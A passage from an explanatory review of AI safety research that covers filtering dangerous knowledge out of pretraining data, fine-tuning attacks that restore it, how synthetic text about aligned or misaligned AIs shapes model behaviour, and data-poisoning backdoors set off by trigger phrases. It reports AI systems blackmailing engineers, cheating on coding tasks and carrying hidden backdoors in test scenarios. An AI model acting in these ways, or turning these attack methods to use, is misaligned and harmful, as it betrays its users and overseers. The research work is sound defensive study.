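| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scored about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may reflect real knowledge, and some probably reflects skill at ruling out unlikely answers. The filtered models scored far higher on the 405 discarded questions than on the rest, so they clearly used such shortcuts.

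A filtered model might also score poorly on WMDP-Bio because it was trained on fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

The evidence that filtering leaves general ability intact is good but not precise. The average score hardly falls in any arm, and in one it rises by almost 2 points. Nearly all of that rise comes from LAMBADA, a test with no obvious connection to biology. With only one model per arm, we can't tell whether identical runs differ by several points on this test or the replacement documents changed more than the team intended.

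### Changing only the midtraining data

None of the released models was filtered only in midtraining, but two pairs in the table use the same main-stage filter and differ only in how strictly the team filtered the last 50 billion tokens. The stricter midtraining filter lowered MMLU by 1.6 points in one pair and 0.7 in the other. In both pairs, it lowered WMDP-Bio scores with the options hidden but raised them with the options shown. All of these differences are small enough to be noise. The lenient filter therefore looks like the better choice for midtraining, at least when the main stage has already been filtered.

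An outsider could add the missing arm, because the team's unfiltered checkpoint from before midtraining, the midtraining data and the filtering code are all public. Training on 50 billion filtered tokens would take about 1,400 H100-hours, which costs less than $5,000 at the median rental price. The team raised the learning rate again at the start of midtraining in every arm, so the published unfiltered model would be a fair baseline.

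Two other arms tested whether adding false information works better than leaving information out. The team had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with subtle errors for one arm and blatant errors for the other, then added the rewritten papers to the midtraining data of a strictly filtered model. This often raised the filtered model's score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers taught the model enough vocabulary to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time don't produce a coherent false belief.

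### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The team imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on the threat-related papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times for each model. Two of the runs adjusted all the weights, and the other two adjusted only a small set of added weights.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal activity on dangerous text while preserving it on harmless text. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its original score after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores also rose, but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. They report that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant as existing post-training methods did.

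Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. People who fine-tune a circuit-broken model for harmless purposes could therefore disable its safeguards by accident.

In the University of Oxford's announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The results don't support a claim that strong, since the scores did rise after further training. In EleutherAI's more careful account, O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance to tampering rather than robustness, and don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

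### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. An assistant with web search could find such text without a user supplying it.

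Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model whenever it processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall. But no defence or combination of defences held when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the papers and then put the abstract in the prompt.

The paper lists several other limits. The models are all the same size, handle only text, have had no instruction tuning and are weaker than other open models of that size. The tests measure knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out. Better attacks may exist, so the measured resistance is an upper bound on the real resistance.

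### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Short passages matter because models can learn from them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, but it picked up some basic French from French phrases scattered through them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. The method has four steps:

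1. Take a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable topics, and select the roughly 600 features related to medicine.
2. Label a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. Extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activate any of them.
3. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.
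4. Run the classifier over the training data. Then either leave the flagged tokens out of the loss, so that the model reads them but doesn't learn to predict them, or also replace them with a placeholder.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Whenever token filtering and document filtering reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

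They express the strength of a filter as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, and document filtering gave about 30. This means document filtering left the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, while replacing tokens left it at the level of one with about 21 million. The smallest model in the series is three times that size, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend below the tested range. The large gap between the two methods is more reliable than the exact number.

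Question-answering tests gave similar results. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. On open questions about health, another language model judged answers from the token-filtered models correct 10 to 20 times less often than answers from the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune each model back to the unfiltered model's level. Token replacement required 13 times as much text as a leading method for removing knowledge after training, while document filtering required 1.5 times as much. O'Brien's team found a far larger advantage for document filtering. The studies differ in subject, model size, post-training method and measure, so it isn't safe to generalize from either study's result.

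Token filtering still left a model able to learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that it wouldn't recognize them. After training to refuse health questions but answer others, the model with replaced tokens refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at almost the same rate. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily have it refuse questions about one filtered subject and answer questions about another.

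### Anthropic's paired runs

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents.

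They compared six ways of finding harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best in a test on synthetic documents, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Running Claude over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so for the main filter they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

For a model they describe only as medium-sized, the filter lowered the score on questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead:

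(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, and the results for maths were noisy. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. The experiment therefore can't show how the filter would affect a model that could answer most of the questions. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

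### Where the studies agree

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biology related to threats | Four types of weapon | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Lead over guessing that the filter removed | Up to half with options shown, about all with options hidden | One third | Nearly all, on two medical exams |
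| Side effects | Small, mainly on MMLU | None significant | Slightly worse at biology |
| Needed more fine-tuning to undo than a post-training method | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

All three studies found that filtering training data with a classifier can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject with little loss of other abilities. The two that tested fine-tuning both found filtering harder to undo than a post-training method. The results aren't fully independent, because Rathi also works at Anthropic, and O'Brien's and Chen's teams both used WMDP.

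A second filtering step helped in O'Brien's study but not in Chen and colleagues'. In O'Brien's study, the classifier kept harmless documents from being removed, and most scores on general tests improved. When Chen and colleagues had Claude check the documents that their small model had flagged, the filtered models did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude had done well. A filter that scores well on labelled examples may therefore still fail in training, which a cheap test run can reveal.

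### The cost to useful biology

The text that helps an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines, so removing it can make a model less useful to them. The average scores capture little of this loss. O'Brien's team tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. Filtered models are probably worse at both, since the filter removes text on those subjects.

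A company that offers a model through its own interface could still give trusted users access to the filtered knowledge. Filtered models can use text in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a specialist database for those users only. Rathi and Radford propose two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model on the removed text, which they expect to be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. The cost to an attacker depends on whether they can get the same text.

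The reply is weaker for open-weight models because the developer can't choose who connects a database to the model. Legitimate researchers and attackers can both supply the missing information.

### Errors in trillions of tokens

Even a very good filter misses a lot of dangerous text in a large corpus. Suppose one token in a thousand concerns the dangerous subject and the filter catches 98.2% of those tokens, the same share of documents that the keyword list caught in its test. About 10 million dangerous tokens would then get through in a run of 550 billion tokens, and about 100 million in a run of 5.5 trillion. The larger number is about two-thirds of the tokens in the entire collection of papers that O'Brien's team used for its attacks.

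Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling errors by deliberately flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Their labels came from language models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training its most capable model has no better model to provide the labels.

The usual answer is to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. O'Brien's team was surprised that removing almost a tenth of all documents did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is the more common danger. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering gave large models a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping everything else. It also made every model somewhat worse at everything, which limits how far a developer would go.

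The available experiments used mostly English text. An English keyword list would miss the same facts written in another language, and none of these studies tested that.

### Attackers with data and computing power

The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. It cost roughly $100 and used about 0.2% of the GPU-hours needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 10,000 fine-tuning steps can also run more.

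They argue that data would be the real obstacle. WMDP's tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons is probably harder to collect than harmless substitutes. This argument is plausible for an individual or a small group, but the obstacle would do little to stop a government or a well-funded organization, which could hire experts and would have less need of the model anyway. Filtering is most effective against people who have a little computing power and no specialist data.

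### Larger models

A more capable model might infer the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain. It might also learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in the prompt. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models. They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining compute, to recover the lost knowledge. EleutherAI has wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with scale but has lacked the compute.

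The only figures from a much larger model come from a company's own tests. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed material on hacking from the training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the results.

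The modest drop doesn't show that filtering fails at scale. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material from midtraining and reinforcement learning tasks, so the model may have been trained on plenty of text about hacking earlier. Moonshot also kept the general coding skills that hacking depends on. O'Brien's team expects filtering to work best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the data, and hacking fits that description less well than specialist biology does.

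### O'Brien's later view

O'Brien has since become more worried about how people use his results. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune the model or put the missing information in the prompt. He fears that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, and gave Moonshot as an example where the publicity arguably went further than the results. Others in the discussion doubted that many companies were making such claims.

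He also criticized his own paper. It reported the failures, but he thinks it was too favourable because it emphasized what filtering could do instead of stressing that filtering is insufficient for models anyone can download. In particular, he thinks the paper was wrong to play down attacks that use a search tool on the grounds that a person could read the search results themselves. He wrote that this argument made sense for the chatbots of 2025, but that by late 2026 AI agents were helping him enormously with his own experiments, even though he already knew how to program.

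O'Brien still thinks the paper demonstrated the risks and called for further work, and he doesn't say that it did harm. But he plans to use it as a case study in how well-intentioned safety research could do more harm than good. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt and that survive fine-tuning. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem that scaling up known techniques won't fix.

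His criticism applies much less to models that stay on a company's servers, where the company controls fine-tuning and can monitor prompts. An attacker would have to get past those defences before the missing knowledge became an obstacle.

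## Training on text about how AI systems behave

Filtering pretraining text changes what a model knows, and the text may also affect how the model tends to behave. Researchers have tested this by changing what the training data says about AI systems. The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. A base model learns to predict how many kinds of people and characters behave, so when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AI systems described in its training data. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that the developers did not intend.

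Anthropic has some indirect evidence that models learn how to behave from text about AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a fictional scenario that gives an AI a chance to sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated such scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction. But safety training that taught good behavior only under the name Claude would produce the same result, so a proper test needs models pretrained on different text.

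### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

Researchers were trying to shape behavior during pretraining before anyone ran that test. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and compared several ways of discouraging offensive language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. The best method overall was conditional training:

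1. A classifier scores every sentence or line of the training data.
2. A program puts one marker before each acceptable sentence and a different marker before each unacceptable one.
3. The model learns to predict the text together with the markers.
4. When people use the model, they start it with the marker for acceptable text.

The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Using the same method only for fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, worked much less well, even with 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The models were tiny, and the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the score would not reflect any toxicity the classifier fails to detect.

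Maini and colleagues applied the same principle to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags that Sam and colleagues later used in their study of timing. A classifier first gave every page a safety score from 0 to 5. The rewritten pages totaled 100 billion tokens. One turned a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

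Both studies suggest that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it if the data marks that text as bad. Neither study specifically changed the training text about AI.

### Four models and what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues, half of them at the safety organization Geodesic Research, ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data:

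| Model | Text about AI in its training data |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The natural amount |
| Filtered | Almost none |
| Negative | The natural amount, plus about 1% synthetic documents about misaligned AIs |
| Positive | The natural amount, plus about 1% synthetic documents about aligned AIs |

The filter used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous" or "kills". The team wanted it to catch every negative portrayal in a labelled test collection, and it removed 9.3% of the web text. Much of that was harmless writing about science, software or the military, so the filtered model differs from the unfiltered one in more than its knowledge of AI.

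To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety and write questions based on them. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. There are 2,671 questions based on articles and 1,503 based on a textbook.

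For each article question, several language models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and often explain why the AI rejected the other option. The full set contains almost 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. The part written by two commercial models cost only about $500 per billion tokens to generate.

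### Results before and after post-training

Each figure is the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The last two columns show the models after post-training. In the final column, the prompt also included a statement that the model was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant told to be harmless, article questions |
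|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Positive | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and most of that effect remained after post-training. Filtering out text about AI helped much less. Combining the filter with the positive documents lowered the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but this advantage mostly disappeared after post-training.

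The unfiltered base model's misalignment score of 45% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two options, so the model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. The experiment gives strong evidence that positive text can create a preference for aligned actions where there was hardly any. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. It consists of a 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, but each was trained only once, and the filter also removed a lot of unrelated text.

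The negative model was the worst of the four as a base model but, surprisingly, did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that was pretrained on a lot of text about it.

Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly covered misuse by people rather than the AI misbehavior the documents describe. The team thinks this mismatch explains why the positive model got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. They also tested the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. These chose the misaligned action 17% and 15% of the time. With the prompt about being harmless, Olmo 2 chose it 8% of the time, slightly better than the positive model. A well-trained ordinary assistant can therefore do about as well as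 the positive model on these questions, but the comparison doesn't show whether the documents would improve such an assistant further.

### Further training and general ability

To test whether harmless fine-tuning would undo these results, the team trained the four assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. All four kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training.

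The team's first public account of the study, based on a smaller fine-tuning set, had reported that the unfiltered and negative models went back to the rates they had as base models, as if post-training had only hidden their earlier tendencies. The revised paper reports no sign of this. The positive model's advantage persists, but the experiment no longer supports the idea that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

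The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the positive one. The paper calls this drop minimal, but scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points each. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the positive model scored 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The negative model did equally badly on PIQA, so the aligned behavior in the documents is probably not the cause. The drop could come from the extra synthetic text, the new order of the data, or ordinary variation between runs. Adding the positive documents only late in training reduced the average drop to about 2 points.

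### Adding the documents early or late

The team also trained models that read the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards, half of it synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. These are the rates on the article questions:

| When the model read the documents | Positive, base model | Positive, assistant | Negative, base model | Negative, assistant |
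|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Documents added late in training had a much stronger effect on the base models. After post-training, the positive model trained on them at the very end performed almost as well as the one trained on ten times as many throughout. This matters to outside researchers because a billion tokens of extra training takes about 29 H100-hours by the six-operations rule, or about $100 at the median rental price. A small group can run dozens of versions for less than the price of one full pretraining run.

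A newer experiment suggests that some benefits do depend on starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. A language model wrote first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents, judging their content against a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training data. The team trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on them only in the final stage, and matched the tokens that both models learned to predict.

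The model trained on the comments from the start followed the written values better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Its lead on the dilemmas was about 4 points in a smaller pair of models (1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) and 19 points in the larger pair. Adding the comments late was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The early start helped only if post-training used answers in the same voice as the comments. Minder and colleagues changed model size and training length together, so either could explain the larger lead. Still, a researcher who tests only late insertion might miss an effect on values that appears in longer runs.

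### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a more capable model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They started with a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another on the same amount of the negative ones, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could hide the documents' effect.

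| Type of test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action | Positive best, negative worst, with small gaps |
| Chat | Deceiving users in real conversations | Positive and negative similar on all but two tests |
| Agents | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

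The first row supports Tice and colleagues' results. A different company found the same order in a much more capable model, even after reasoning training, and also on the textbook questions. All three models scored far better than the academic ones, so the documents had less room to help.

The other rows limit the finding considerably. In the two chat tests that separated the models, the positive model was less likely to blackmail someone, but the negative model scored better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on the chat tests as the model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures may help a model learn good behavior later, whichever way the stories end. That would fit the earlier study, where the negative model improved a lot in post-training. But that model was trained on the negative documents throughout pretraining.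 When Tice and colleagues added them late, as OpenAI did, the finished assistants were worse than the unfiltered one, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

OpenAI describes its results as preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, did not mix in ordinary text, and started at midtraining. The study is a good reason to doubt that these particular documents make agents safer, but it is much weaker evidence about other documents.

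### Documents about character and reasons

Anthropic's results with other documents are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic texts about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They tested the models as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, an AI about to be wiped learns from company emails that the engineer in charge is having an affair. A large, well-constructed set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

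OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and reinforcement learning, so nobody can yet say which difference matters. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic's texts describe a whole character and the reasons for its choices, while the documents OpenAI used mostly show AIs choosing correctly in particular situations. Another is that Anthropic's later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's covered only maths, code and reasoning.

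The Anthropic study also shows that other remedies can cost less than such documents. In a separate experiment, training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehavior across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Many outside groups could afford this post-training method. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of documents, conversations and varied reinforcement learning add up.

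### Why good answers may not mean good behavior

A model that picks the aligned option in a quiz may still behave badly as an agent. Tice and colleagues concede that their questions are simplistic and measure tendencies. They say that models with 6.9 billion parameters can't manage long tasks with tools, and that they chose to use their compute to compare several weaker models. They also checked that the questions can detect misalignment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models that the team had deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned also scored worse.

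These checks show that the questions can identify an openly misaligned model, but not that a better score means a safer agent. OpenAI's results suggest that it may not.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found an even clearer gap between words and actions. They invented a game in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then taught all the models the task with 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that documents about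 a model's intended values can determine what it learns from otherwise identical fine-tuning.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an evaluation based on questions would have missed the change.

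The same study tested rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Training on documents about the charter raised the share of choices that followed these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This is a problem because the method's main promise is to cover situations that developers can't demonstrate.

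The game may exaggerate the weakness. An example of the exact decision the model must make is far more informative than a general document, and preferring profit in a shipping game isn't dangerous. The team also acknowledges that companies may use better methods. But real post-training contains mistakes, such as tasks that reward cheating, and good documents would have to withstand far more than 164 such mistakes.

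### How closely the documents match the questions

Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents from the article questions, with thousands of documents for each question, so a model could do well on those questions by learning which answer belongs to which situation. They address this objection with the textbook questions, which they did not use to generate any documents. The misalignment rate on the textbook questions still fell from 40% to 6%.

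That is good evidence against memorization, but it doesn't show how far the effect extends, because the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping subjects. Stories about kind AI companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than the main documents. Tice and colleagues say the main reason may be that the main documents are more similar to the test. They also point out that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from everyday life to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's success with stories in more capable models fits the last explanation.

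Personality tests also suggest a narrow effect. The positive base model showed fewer signs of manipulativeness and callousness than the unfiltered one, but ordinary traits such as openness hardly changed. Post-training removed most of the differences.

### Whether to remove discussion of AI risk

Removing all text about misaligned AI from training data would have drawbacks, even if training on that text is harmful. A model trained without it would be less useful for safety research and worse at explaining AI risk to the public. It might also handle its own training worse. If it found a way to earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning, it would have less background from which to infer that cheating is unwanted.

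The team largely agrees. O'Brien, a co-author of both this study and *Deep Ignorance*, says they chose not to make filtering a central recommendation because positive documents improved alignment far more. These documents often describe a misaligned action and the reasons to reject it, so the model still learns about the risk.

Some narrow filtering may be worthwhile. Tice and colleagues cite detailed texts on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect monitoring. O'Brien raises a similar question about the public reports on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Future models will be trained on these reports unless developers filter them out, and he says it is unclear how much the reports would help a misaligned model.

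Stories about AI may not be the main source of the danger. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system could seek them whatever it had read about other AIs. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but says it is unclear whether it is the most important risk. Positive documents might still help if they gave a system better goals to begin with, but none of these experiments tests a model capable of seeking power and resources over a long period.

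### Bad advice still spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues hoped positive documents would protect against it. They fine-tuned all four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned whichever dataset they used, and none of the four kinds of pretraining gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the risky financial advice, the positive model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

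The paper reports this as a negative result. O'Brien says the team has since been working on a midtraining method inspired by inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original technique, which adds an explicit request for the bad behavior to the training prompts. If the prompt tells a model to cheat on a coding test, the request accounts for the cheating, and the model is less likely to learn to cheat when nobody asks. The midtraining version is meant to give the model a similar explanation before it trains on bad examples, so that they change its character less. O'Brien describes the results so far as "modestly positive" and says the method is not ready for production.

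## Poisoned data, toxic data and changes to the training method

Tice and colleagues added documents to pretraining to make a model behave better. An outsider could try to make a model behave worse by publishing text that its developer later collects from the web. This is called data poisoning, and its usual aim is to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, then does something the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

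### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

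They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from random weights, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. With three seeds per combination, they trained 72 models in total. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger, a behavior researchers can measure without post-training the model.

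With 100 documents the backdoor didn't take hold, but with 250 it worked at every size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already produces visibly garbled text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to poison.

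Testing whether more clean pretraining text dilutes the poison required new pretraining runs, because a finished model has already been trained on a fixed amount of text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, but fine-tuning could not show that the pattern holds when the model and its pretraining data grow together.

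The team studied some of the details with much less compute by resuming the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia from its halfway checkpoint and adding a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned samples when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor.

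That last result leaves some doubt about whether the findings apply to commercial models, which train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and so on much more clean text after each poisoned document. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more poisoned documents.

### What survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested whether backdoors survive post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and applied preference training.

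| Intended behavior | Trigger needed | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the confidential text in the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Favor a certain product or a false fact | No | Persisted |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

The gibberish backdoor clearly persisted even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is not far from the 420,000 tokens that were enough in the later study, although the documents differed. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage.

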